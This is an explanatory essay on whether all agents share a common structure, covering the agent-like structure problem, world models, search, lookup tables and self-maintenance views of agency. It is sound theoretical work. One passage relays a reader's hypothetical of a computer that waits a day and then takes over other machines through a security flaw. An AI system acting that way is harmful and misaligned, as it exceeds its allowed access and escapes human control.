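# Whether all agents share a common physical or computational structure

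## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is something that acts to bring about particular outcomes. People are the standard case, but biologists, economists and computer scientists extend the word to bacteria, companies and some programs. This raises the question of whether all agents share some internal structure, physical or computational, or whether the word groups together different mechanisms whose effects happen to look similar from outside.

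Three simple systems show the difficulty. A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature. In older ones, a strip made of two metals bends as the air cools, closing a circuit that starts the heater. As the air warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. *The Things We Do* describes an ancient device based on the same principle, the water clock of Ktesibios, which kept the water in a vessel at a constant level much as a modern flush toilet does.

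The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food. If someone drops a sugar cube into the water, the sugar spreads out in a gradient and the cell swims towards the higher concentration. John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agency, used this example in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He said existing models of the cell are simple dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop, and their makers have no way to extract goals or a world model from them.

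A conventional chess program works differently from both. It stores the rules, uses them to generate the positions that would follow from each legal move and each reply, scores those positions, and plays the move with the best prospects.

A thermostat, a bacterium and a chess program all reach or hold an outcome despite disturbances such as an open window, a current in the water or a good opponent. Their internal parts have little visible in common. The chess program has a part that predicts the consequences of actions and a part that compares them, while the thermostat has a strip of metal. Only the bacterium has a membrane that its own chemistry builds and repairs. A proposed common structure that fits one of the three well tends to fit the others badly. Anyone who claims that all agents share a structure must either find it at a level more abstract than metal, proteins and code or deny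 that all three are agents.

### Behaviour and structure

A system's behaviour is what it does in response to what it observes. Mathematically, behaviour is a function, a set of input-output pairs that doesn't specify how the system produces each output. Structure is the mechanism that produces the outputs. *Behavior versus structure*, an explanatory page by the research group Dovetail, gives *x* + *x* and 2*x* as a minimal example of two structures with the same behaviour. Sorting programs are a more realistic example. Quicksort divides a list around a chosen element and then sorts each part, while bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring elements, and both return the same sorted list. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that calculate it.

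Agent-like behaviour means reliably pushing the world towards a narrow set of outcomes across varied circumstances. Agent-like structure means any internal organisation that someone proposes agents share, most often a world model, a representation of goals and a search process.

The distinction between studying an object's behaviour and studying its organisation goes back at least to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called the first kind of study "behavioristic", meaning that it relates an object's output to its input and leaves out its organisation, and the second "functional". They found that a single behavioristic scheme covered both machines and organisms. They argued that a torpedo that homes on its target behaves purposefully because the remaining error continually corrects its course, while a clock, though designed for a purpose, does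 not, because its movement tends towards no final condition. They found deep functional differences between organisms and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, machines consist largely of metal, and the two conduct electricity in different ways.

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared materials, energy and signalling speeds, but two systems can differ in all of these and still share a pattern of control. The claim that agents share a structure therefore has a computational version and a physical one. In the computational version, agents share a pattern of information processing, which metal, neurons or a roomful of clerks could carry out equally well. In the physical version, they share a way of organising matter and energy, such as a boundary that the system maintains by its own activity. A detailed computer simulation of a bacterium shows the difference, because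 it reproduces whatever information processing goes on in the cell but maintains no membrane. A third position is that agents share no inner structure of either kind.

Some of the current interest in this question comes from research on AI safety. Safety researchers care about a system's structure because tests sample only some of the situations the system may meet, and its structure determines what it does in the rest.

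### How the question took its present form

Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, had asked similar questions earlier. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the 1943 essay was central to the field's foundation. Philosophers had also asked similar questions, notably Daniel Dennett in his work on the intentional stance, his name for predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

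Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the recent discussion to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant wrote that this question was not well specified, since he did not know what either phrase should mean. He asked instead whether anyone could define the terms so that the implication is true, useful and in the spirit of the original question. He mostly thought not, but considered the attempt worthwhile. It is easy to make the implication true by defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, but then the implication is empty.

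*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) took up a sharper statement that Thomas Kwa had put together a few months earlier, with a prize attached: any system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth explained what the terms should mean and what a proof or disproof would have to show. A reader, Thane Ruthenis, objected that the statement needed the word "robustly". The interesting case is a thermostat that would hold the temperature even while a hostile civilisation tried to cool the room, rather than an ordinary one that copes with mild weather. Wentworth replied that he had meant robustness all along, and added it to the statement.

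Two years later, Alex Altair led a team of six that tried to formalize the idea mathematically. Altair (2024) reports in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that they produced no theorem, or even a conjecture in the strict sense, because several central terms were still undefined. Later papers proved a narrower claim about world models alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved it in *General agents contain world models* for systems that observe their surroundings completely, and Nayebi (2026) extended the approach in *What Capable Agents Must Know* to systems that observe only part of their surroundings.

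### The loop between a policy and its environment

Nearly all of this work models the world as a policy and an environment, each with an internal state. At each step, the environment emits an observation. The policy uses it to update its internal state, or memory, and outputs an action. The action changes the environment's state, and the environment emits the next observation.

A policy is any rule that determines what a system does from what it has observed. Altair uses the word to avoid assuming that the system is an agent. The environment is everything the policy acts on and receives observations from. The two are mathematically symmetrical, so one could swap the labels, and nothing in the mathematics marks either one as the agent.

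Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. This is a known weakness of the picture, because real agents are made of the same material as their surroundings. A bacterium, for example, constantly exchanges matter with the water around it. Altair's team accepted the clean division as a simplification. It is a bigger problem for those who think that agents share a physical organisation, because much of what they need to explain is how a system becomes separate from its surroundings.

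In a small example, a room with a heater has three states (cold, mild and hot), and the policy chooses between two actions (heater on and heater off). The table gives the probability of each next state.

| State now | Heater | Next state cold | Next state mild | Next state hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| cold | off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mild | on | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| mild | off | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
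| hot | on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hot | off | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is a controlled Markov process. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. It specifies no reward or goal. The room also meets the conditions on environments in Richens and colleagues' theorem. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change over time, and some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other.

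The thermostat rule turns the heater on when the room is cold and off otherwise. In the long run it keeps the room mild 75 per cent of the time, and no policy does better in this room. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step keeps the room mild 39 per cent of the time. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible performance on a task, so on this task the thermostat rule has zero regret and the coin-tossing policy has about 36 percentage points. A third policy, a heater jammed on, drives the room to hot from any starting point and keeps it there.

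A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment. Here the world model would be the table, or some approximation to it. Richens and colleagues count any estimate of such probabilities as a world model if its error stays within a stated bound. A record of the present state alone, such as "the room is cold", does not qualify. A search process is a part of a system that takes in a goal or problem and returns a plan that does well on it, whether or not the process lists the options one by one.

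Suppose an engineer builds a controller from the table and a search process, and sets its goal to "mild". The search returns a plan to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off otherwise, which is the thermostat rule. Nobody watching only the room and the switch could tell this controller from a strip of metal. But if the engineer changes the goal to "hot", the search returns a new plan, while the strip goes on as before.

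### Lookup tables and description length

The thermostat rule could also exist as a lookup table, a policy stored as a list that pairs every possible history of observations with an action. The policy finds the row that matches the history so far and outputs the action listed there. Even for this room, the table needs 88,572 rows to cover every sequence of up to ten temperature readings, and each further reading roughly triples that number.

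These tables matter because any behaviour over a limited time, however intelligent it looks, can be reproduced by one, yet a table seems to have no agent-like structure. Garrabrant nevertheless declined to treat a giant table as a straightforward counterexample. Perhaps only something with agent-like architecture could find a table that behaves like an agent, in which case the architecture lies in the table's history.

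Altair proposes to exclude such tables by their size. A policy's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language. At one bit per action, the ten-step table takes 88,572 bits for its actions alone. The phrase "on if cold, else off", which has twenty characters, takes 160 bits in a common computer encoding. The comparison depends on the language, and the phrase needs something to interpret it, but the gap triples with every step, so no reasonable choice of language closes it.

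### Entropy, mutual information and Markov blankets

Some of the arguments depend on how much information a system has about its surroundings, which information theory can measure. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

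Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one thing by learning another. It equals the entropy of the first minus the average entropy that remains once you know the second. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight and writes the result on a slip of paper. If the writer never makes a mistake, the slip carries 1 bit about the coin. If the writer gets it wrong one time in ten, the slip carries about 0.53 bits, and if the writer chooses heads or tails at random, it carries 0 bits.

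In the room example, these measures quantify "a narrow set of outcomes". The long-run entropy of the room's state is 1.42 bits under the coin-tossing policy and 0.81 bits under the thermostat rule. The mutual information between the room's state and the action taken is zero for the coin-tosser and 0.81 bits for the thermostat rule. The jammed heater is an awkward case because it shares no information with the room, yet it reduces the entropy of the room's state to zero.

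A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Given the blanket, the mutual information between inside and outside is zero bits. For example, if the inside is the bend of the metal strip and the outside is the window, the air temperature at the strip is a blanket between them. An open window makes a bent strip more likely, but only by cooling the air, so once you know the air temperature at the strip, learning whether the window is open doesn't help you predict the bend.

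The concept belongs to probability theory and is neutral between accounts of agents. Wentworth uses it to separate a search process from the rest of the system containing it, while some theorists of living things use it to separate an organism from its surroundings.

### Selection theorems

A selection theorem is a proof that any system performing well enough at certain tasks must have a certain internal property. The name comes from Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), which used it more loosely for any result about what kind of agent natural selection, training or market competition will favour in a broad class of environments. Its examples included the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising expected utility. This equivalence concerns only behaviour. A year later, when explaining the agent-like structure problem,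 Wentworth said that results of this kind would not count towards solving it.

In a related distinction, Nayebi notes that classical results in control theory show that a controller can achieve the best possible performance using a world model, but not that it must have one. The thermostat rule, for example, is optimal at keeping the room mild without a world model.

### Where the views divide

Four views have serious defenders. The architectural view holds that all agents share a computational organisation of world model, goals and search, though these may be much rougher than a chess program's. A second view holds that agents share a physical organisation, characterised by self-maintenance and boundaries, with living cells as the central case. A third, which descends from Dennett, holds that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal structure.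 The fourth holds that agents resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no core that all of them share.

These views differ on whether a system can control an outcome without containing information about the world. The jammed heater suggests that it sometimes can, but requiring the control to be robust may rule such cases out. The views also differ on whether a system needs a world model to be competent at many goals rather than a single fixed one, and on what would count as finding a structure inside a system. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint sketched a program that interleaves modelling with planning so thoroughly that nobody who inspected its memory would find a stored model, although it should choose the same plan as a program that keeps the two separate. Finally, the views differ on which apparent agents a theory can exclude, and on whether a theory is wrong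 if it denies agency to thermostats or chess programs.

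## The view that agents share an architecture of world model, goals and search

The architectural view rests on how hard it is to hit a narrow target in many different surroundings. Suppose some houses have the heater's switch wired backwards, so that "on" turns the heater off and "off" turns it on. The thermostat rule fails in these houses. If the room starts cold, the rule presses "on", so the heater stays off and the room stays cold. If the room starts mild, the rule presses "off", which runs the heater, and the room soon gets hot and stays hot.

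A policy that does well in both kinds of house has to determine which kind it is in. When the room is cold, it can press "on" and wait. With normal wiring, the temperature fails to rise one time in ten, while with reversed wiring it never rises, so two failures in a row are a hundred times more likely if the wiring is reversed. The policy must then remember the result and use it to decide which way to press.

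If there are only two kinds of house, a short rule is enough, which is to follow the thermostat rule and swap the buttons after two failures in a row. If houses differ in twenty yes-or-no respects, such as whether a window leaks or whether the heater responds late, there are 1,048,576 kinds, and a policy with a separate rule for each would need as many rules. A policy that records its findings needs only twenty bits of memory for them, some knowledge of how each respect affects the room, and one procedure for working out which presses lead to a mild room. The findings and the knowledge together amount to a world model, the procedure is a search process, and a mild room is the goal.

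Thane Ruthenis gave a more general version of this argument in the discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. To control a distant part of the world, a system has to control the chain of causes that leads there and offset everything else that acts on the same spot. Both tasks require it to predict effects and counteract them in advance. It will also meet new disturbances, with limited memory and time, so it needs a general way to work out a solution from what it knows. Ruthenis added that the argument requires the target to be exposed to the world, because if something shields it from most influences, simple rules can handle the rest.

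The weak point in Ruthenis's argument is the claim that whatever internal process allows a system to predict and counteract is a world model "by definition". Few people would deny that, on that reading, the policy with two buttons and one bit of memory already has a small world model. The dispute is about how a system's information is organised. A system might hold all the information it needs in scattered form, with no part that stores a picture of the world and no other part that consults it.

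### Wentworth's statement of the problem

Thomas Kwa offered a prize of 5,000 dollars for a precise theorem and its proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of some well-motivated weaker statement. Wentworth then set out what he would accept as a solution. The premise is that a system, despite disturbances, reliably brings distant parts of the world into a small region of their state space, the set of all conditions they could be in. The conclusion is that the system contains a world model and a search process. This only has to hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or optimising power grows, so one exceptional system that lacks both parts would not refute it.

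Wentworth models the world as a network of variables, linked where they influence each other directly, and treats one region of the network as the system. Nested Markov blankets then provide a measure of distance. A thermostat's strip touches the air beside it, which mixes with the rest of the air in the room, and the room loses heat to the street. The strip can affect the street only through the layers between them. The requirement that the target be far away also excludes rocks, which keep only themselves in a narrow range of states.

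Wentworth defines the search process and the world model by their inputs and outputs. The search process turns goals into plans and must accept a fairly broad range of goals. The world model takes in observations, updates itself and answers queries from the search process. The goal will probably refer to something in the world model, as "keep the room mild" refers to a variable for temperature. Wentworth calls the exact form of the queries a wide-open question.

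These definitions make this a claim about modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact only through narrow channels. The goal that goes into the search process and the plan that comes out should form a Markov blanket around it. Once you know both, knowing the search's inner workings gives you no more information about the rest of the system. The answers the search gets from the world model must count as part of its problem, because otherwise they would carry information past the blanket. Wentworth requires the blanket to hold only statistically. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in a brain's world model gets past the blanket, but it is random noise and carries no information.

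This is why he does not count behavioural equivalence as evidence of shared structure. The coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem from control theory show at most that a successful system acts as if it had a certain structure. They apply equally to the engineer's controller and the metal strip.

Wentworth also requires a framework rich enough to describe the everyday world. It must allow for facts the system cannot observe, and for a number of possible states that grows exponentially with the size of the world. It must be able to describe a neural network or an organism without becoming unmanageably large. The three-state room meets none of these requirements, so a theorem that held only for rooms like it would not solve the problem.

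### Search and the argument from compression

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that search can begin with the scarcest resource and plan around it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, notices that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they find a gap in the calendar first and then choose whichever shop is near. If they need frozen food, they move the trip to a time when they will be going straight home. Wentworth was replying to researchers who had concluded that training would never produce search. He thought they shared a common but too narrow picture of search as listing possible actions and checking the consequences of each, which is far too slow for most real problems.

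Route-finding programs work in a similar way. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program solves smaller problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and uses rules of thumb to decide which of them to focus on. A general method for producing such rules is to ignore most of the constraints. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length helps you decide which corridors to try first. Wentworth observed that these rules depend heavily on the environment but much less on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for road trips between almost any two towns, but not for moderating an online debate.

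Wentworth argues that search will appear in trained systems because training favours compact policies. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A compact policy needs only a few of them to have particular values. The rest can vary freely, so many more settings of the network implement that policy, and training is more likely to find one. If the system faces many kinds of problem, a compact policy will tend to use a few general parts instead of many specialised ones, and a search process is a very general part. Wentworth took the core of this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on trained systems that themselves carry out optimisation.

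He also argued that recursion favours a part that takes in a goal and returns a plan, which is the interface sought in the agent-like structure problem. A program that breaks a long route into shorter ones can use the same procedure on each piece if the procedure accepts any start and end point. A search process with a fixed goal could not call itself in this way.

Ivan Vendrov objected to the compression argument in the comments. He said the standard explanation for why large networks generalise is that training penalises large parameter values, and a policy with small parameters need not have a short description. If training found compact policies, he argued, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in 2022 they could manage only about twofold before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a policy that leaves even half of the directions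 in parameter space free to vary already occupies an enormous region. Those directions also need not line up with individual parameters, so engineers may be unable to delete anything. He had preliminary mathematical evidence, not yet published, that small parameters and short descriptions go together.

Vendrov also pointed out that recursion needs an architecture that can loop, which transformers, the dominant networks at the time, could not do within a single pass. He still came to think inner search was more likely than he had before, because Wentworth had shown that general methods for producing rules of thumb exist. The compression argument gives some reason to expect search in systems shaped by training or evolution, but people who largely accepted its conclusion disagreed about its key premise, that training favours short descriptions.

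Wentworth's definition of search may also be too broad, which would make his conclusion easier to prove but less informative. Oliver Sourbut noted that the definition seems to cover inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, since that procedure takes in a problem and returns the best solution. He would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that propose options and then evaluate them. *Searching for Search* similarly reports that clear examples of search exist, but that attempts to describe the wider class quickly show that nobody knows what search is in general.

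### Altair's formalism

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* outlines a theorem based on the compression idea. In Altair's working version of agent-like structure, the world model starts without information about which world it is in and is updated with each observation. A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values determines which outcome to aim for. Altair expects the class of agent-like structures to include much more than perfect versions of this scheme.

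The formalism starts with a class of environments, the different worlds a policy might operate in. For a trained network, these could be the different kinds of training data. All the environments share one set of possible states, so that performance can be compared across them. They may differ in how actions change the state and in what the policy observes. The formalism also has a class of policies, which should include lookup tables, ideal agents, approximate agents and whatever algorithms real networks use.

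The environments have to be varied, and Altair shows why with mazes. Suppose that every environment is a maze without loops and that a policy succeeds if it ever reaches the end. Then the rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds, because someone who follows it walks down each corridor, turns at any dead end and comes back along the other side until they reach the exit. The rule needs no map and no comparison of routes, so success in these mazes implies nothing about a policy's inner structure. But the same rule can lead in circles forever if the maze has loops and the exit is in the middle, beside walls that do not connect to the outer one.

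The choice of performance measure matters too. The wall-follower reaches the exit, but it may walk almost every corridor twice on the way. If the test counted steps and let policies run the same maze repeatedly, a policy that remembered the layout would soon outperform the wall-follower.

The next step is to run every policy in every environment and give each one an overall score at time *t*, written perf(π, *t*), where π stands for the policy. Altair's natural candidate is expected utility: assign a value to each state and average over the environments according to how probable each one is. If the class of environments is infinite, they cannot all be equally probable, and he suggests giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A filter then discards every policy that scores below a threshold *r* or takes more than *n* bits to write down. The survivors form the set

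POL(*t*, *r*, *n*) = { π : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *n* }.

The cap on length, *n*, removes lookup tables, but a cap that is too low would also remove the agents, since a very short program cannot do much. Altair therefore sets *n* at no less than the length of some policy that is an agent. Raising the performance threshold *r* without limit would eventually remove every policy too. If actions are binary, a policy can produce at most 2ᵗ different sequences of actions in *t* steps, so only finitely many scores are possible. To avoid this, he replaces *r* with a shortfall δ, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal.

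Finally, the formalism needs a measure of how agent-like a policy's structure is, struct(π), which runs from 0 to 1. An ideal agent would score 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. The hoped-for theorem is that every surviving policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

for some known function ε. If ε came out at 0.2 for a particular system, that system would have at least 0.8 of the structure of an ideal agent. If ε were always 1, the inequality would be true and worthless. The hope is that ε shrinks towards 0 as the policies run for longer and the shortfall closes. (The post has δ going to infinity in this limit, which must be a slip, since a large shortfall means poor performance.) Someone could then take a network's size, running time and performance and calculate a minimum amount of agent structure without looking inside it.

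Altair gives little more than the type of each object, such as "a function from policies to numbers between 0 and 1". Nobody has specified the class of environments, the performance measure, the language that fixes a policy's length or, most importantly, struct, so the outline falls short of a conjecture. He also allows that ε might never reach 0, because some policies might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure.

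A theorem of this form, if proved, would give only a minimum amount of structure, and a system might contain much more. When asked about agents hidden inside larger systems, Altair said that the bound would miss an agent that had no effect on performance during the measured period.

He listed several weaker or different results that someone might prove instead. One was that any policy that does better than average must contain some agent structure, and another was that well-performing policies end up with a model of their particular environment. Later work has made the most progress on the second of these. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measured how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment, but they note that their approach "sidesteps questions of the structure and architecture".

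### Lookup tables

The standard objection to inferring structure from behaviour is that a lookup table could produce the same behaviour, and the standard reply is that the table must grow over time. In Altair's setting each observation is a single bit, so there are 2 possible histories after one step, 4 after two and 2ᵗ after *t*. A table that covers every history up to step *t* therefore needs 2 + 4 + ... + 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2 rows.

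| Steps | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 265 | about 1.2 × 10⁸⁰ |

The last figure is close to the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. At one observation per second, the table would reach it in under four and a half minutes. If the description can be at most a billion bits long and each row takes one bit, a complete table can cover at most 28 steps. A program that calculates its actions stays the same length however long it runs.

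This reply works only if the environments are varied enough to produce all those histories. Suppose the class contains just 1,000 environments, and both they and the policy are deterministic. Each environment then produces a single history, so the table needs at most 1,000 rows for each step, or 265,000 for 265 steps. A policy could pass such a test by memorising the table, despite the cap on length.

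A table can also shrink through compression. Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, calculated how far in *Ruling out lookup tables* (2025). He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and searches through them, even if it stores them in code. The best code gives short labels to entries that appear often and long labels to rare ones. If the table has *m* entries in all, and the *i*-th distinct entry appears *nᵢ* times, the smallest possible table takes

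*L* = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) bits.

This is the number of entries multiplied by the entropy of a randomly chosen entry. The search and decoding programs add to this amount.

Harwood's example is a program one million bits long that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If every input and output in the test is different, each entry appears once and the formula becomes *m* log₂ *m*. This reaches one million bits at about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 input-output pairs. If the program answers more than about 31,500 inputs correctly, it cannot be a lookup table.

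The result depends on his definition. A table that lists its inputs in a standard order need not store them, because each row's position identifies its input. Such a table can be much smaller than the formula allows. It still grows with each new row, unless the outputs follow a pattern that a shorter program could use.

Programs that mix calculation with lookup are harder to classify. Harwood considers a program that calculates the last digit of a whole number and then looks up the square of that digit in a table with ten rows. The program has a fixed length and handles every whole number. He counts it as really computing the function, because the step that extracts the last digit captures something important about the function. A critic in the comments replied that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that which algorithm a program uses matters far more than whether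 it is a table.

The more serious problem for the architectural view is that a policy can sort situations into a few types and look up a response to each. Such a policy is short, runs indefinitely, and contains neither a search process nor a world model. The thermostat rule works this way, and the wall-follower comes close. The cap on length rules out giant tables but not these policies, so the performance filter has to rule them out. Harwood called his result a "very weak" selection theorem, since it shows only that a program is not a table.

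Altair's alternative is to exclude tables by requiring robustness. For any finite table, there may be a larger class of environments in which it does badly because it has no row for some of the histories that arise there. A policy with agent structure may still do well, since it can work out what to do in unfamiliar situations. But this argument depends on choosing the environments after the table. If the environments and the length of the test are fixed first, some larger table will pass. Robustness therefore rules out tables in general only if the range of environments keeps growing or there is also a cap on the table's length.

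Garrabrant extended his point about a table's history to a wider claim that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to your attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables will behave like an agent, but somebody has to pick it out from the others.

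Including an agent's history makes the claim much harder to refute, but a thermostat then satisfies it because an engineer designed it, and the claim no longer implies anything about the thermostat's own parts. The discussion under Wentworth's post ran into the same difficulty. One reader imagined a computer that waits a day and then takes over other machines through a security flaw, with no world model or planning of its own. Another answered that computers almost never start out in such a condition, and that the likely explanation includes a programmer who does have a world model. The response was that lumps of matter almost never start out as programmers either, and that a person is far more complicated than a program that exploits one flaw. Anyone who appeals to history therefore needs to specify how far back to look.

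*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) proposes that a large language model is like a table of small programs, each with only a few steps, that can feed their results to one another. In 2019, its author would have expected any system this capable to pursue goals ruthlessly, but instead found "capable behavior without apparent agent structure". In the author's experience, the models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to make a better plan. The author also wonders whether the optimisation lies in the training process, which would fit Garrabrant's clause about history.

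The proposal is tentative. Its author concedes that a model can perform many more steps in sequence when it writes out long chains of reasoning, which might make the proposal moot, and gives a 55 per cent probability that language models are agents. Commenters replied that people also rely mostly on shallow rules of thumb, and that a model can consult its earlier internal states as well as the words it has written. The evidence also cannot settle the matter, because the author infers a lack of structure from how the models behave, and whether anyone can infer structure from behaviour is the question at issue.

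### A planner that stores no world model

Alex Flint objects to the assumption that agents are modular. He imagines an agent that forms a world model and then searches for a plan, doing both by some kind of gradient descent, a method that improves a guess through many small corrections. He then interleaves the two steps in a new program, which can start with any plan. The program draws some candidate world models at random, scores each by how well it fits the observations, and adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models that score well. Then it draws new models and repeats.

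For example, suppose the plan is the setting of a dial and there are two candidate models. The best setting is 20 according to the first model and 30 according to the second, and in each case the penalty is the square of the distance from the best setting. The observations give the models weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An ordinary planner works out these weights, stores them as its view of the world, and then calculates the setting with the lowest average penalty, which is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22.

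Flint's planner draws one of the two models, weighs it against the observations, moves the dial a little towards that model's best setting and discards the model. At equal distances, the pull towards 20 is four times as strong as the pull towards 30. The pulls balance at 22, and the dial settles there if the adjustments gradually shrink. Between steps, the program stores only the dial setting and the observations, so its memory contains no record that the first model is four times as credible as the second.

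Flint's planner refutes the architectural view only if a world model must be a separate part with a Markov blanket around it. The planner has no such part, but it does have information from which one can predict the effects of actions, because the observations and the scoring rule together determine how credible each model is. The example therefore counts against the claim that capable systems must keep information about the world in one place, but not against the claim that they need it.

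Another reader suggested that a powerful system might search within something other than a model of the world. Mathematicians can convert many hard problems into one another, so a system could translate its task into an abstract puzzle, search for the puzzle's solution and translate the answer back. The translation would still have to reflect how the world works for the answer to be useful, so here too the system would contain information about the world, though perhaps not in a form that fits Wentworth's definition.

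Altair's cap on description length does not exclude Flint's planner, whose program is about as short as the ordinary one. Flint's planner is slower, however. In the dial example, the ordinary planner evaluates two models once each, while Flint's evaluates a model at every step and may take thousands of steps. Flint said that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of such a program has to separate modelling from planning. Such a theorem would need a limit on computation as well as on length, and Altair's outline has no limit on computation.

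An example in the same discussion gives some support to the idea. A computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps those that collect the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. The system improves over time, but its world model is hard to locate. To speed it up, an engineer trains a program on video from the robots to predict how a design will perform, then searches for designs with good predicted results. The faster system has an obvious world model and an obvious search process, and the engineer added them only for efficiency. But the commenter who gave the example suspected that this is only one way to organise information for action, and that engineers favour it because it is clean. The example is also a single case, so it does not show that pressure for efficiency always produces a separate world model and search process.

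### Rice's theorem and the burden of disproof

Some people expect Rice's theorem, a general result in the theory of computation, to defeat the claim that agents share an architecture. The theorem states that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Steering the world into a narrow set of outcomes looks like a property that some programs have and others lack. If programs had agent-like structure exactly when they behaved like agents, and an algorithm could recognise that structure in their code, it could also determine which programs behave like agents, which the theorem rules out.

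Wentworth was not persuaded by this objection, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. The objection also depends on how the claim is stated. Rice's theorem rules out an exact match between a behaviour and a structure that an algorithm can always recognise. Wentworth claims only that the behaviour implies the structure with high probability, which can be true even if no algorithm can sort every program into agents and non-agents. Altair lists the formal undecidability of agent structure among the results that someone might one day prove.

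Wentworth argued that, in general, a proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks, because showing that one fails does not show that the others do. He gave Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a model, because Gödel proved it for one system of arithmetic but the argument extends in an obvious way to any system that is expressive enough. A disproof must also hold under realistic assumptions about the environment, such as a finite speed for signals and physical laws that are the same everywhere. Without such assumptions, one could "prove" that learning is impossible, because some classes of function take exponentially many examples to learn.

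This is a reasonable standard for the claim that some precise version of the idea is true, but it also makes the idea very hard to refute. A reader asked whether a single system that steers the world without a world model or planning would be enough to refute it. Wentworth said that it could be in principle, but that he would not be surprised if such a case showed only that the problem description was missing something. Readers offered bombs, pathogens, black holes and natural selection as counterexamples, and others in the discussion answered several of these by adding conditions, such as that the system's actions must depend on the situation it starts from. Each condition may be sensible, but if people can add new ones after every counterexample, the claim makes no firm prediction until someone sets its terms in advance.

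## The view that agents share a physical organisation

Defenders of a physical account start with the example of a bacterium rather than a chess program. They hold that the bacterium is an agent because it takes in energy and material and uses them to maintain itself, whether or not it also contains a world model or a search process.

One attraction of this view is that it explains how agents can have goals of their own. A thermostat gets its target from whoever set the dial and lasts just as long if the room stays cold, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues argue in *The Physics of Life* (2025) that organisms have intrinsic goals, such as staying alive, growing and replicating, which most non-living systems lack.

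### Work cycles and self-maintenance

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. He was puzzled that physics describes events but not actions, yet people readily say that a bacterium, which is just a physical system, swims up a sugar gradient to get food. He tentatively proposed that such a system must be able to reproduce and to complete a thermodynamic work cycle.

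In a work cycle, a system draws energy from a source, uses some of it to move or build something, and returns to its starting condition, so it can repeat the process. A boulder that rolls downhill and flattens a fence does work only once, because nothing in the boulder carries it back uphill. *E. coli* uses the energy in its food to pump protons out through its membrane. As the protons flow back in, they turn the filaments that propel the cell, and the cell then pumps them out again.

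The reproduction condition rules out steam engines, which complete work cycles but do not build other steam engines. The work-cycle condition rules out crystals, which can seed more crystals with the same pattern but do not complete work cycles. The reproduction condition may rule out too much, since a mule is sterile but searches for food and avoids danger much as a horse does. A defender could reply that the mule's cells reproduce, but then the mule would count as an agent because of its cells, even though the whole animal does the searching and avoiding.

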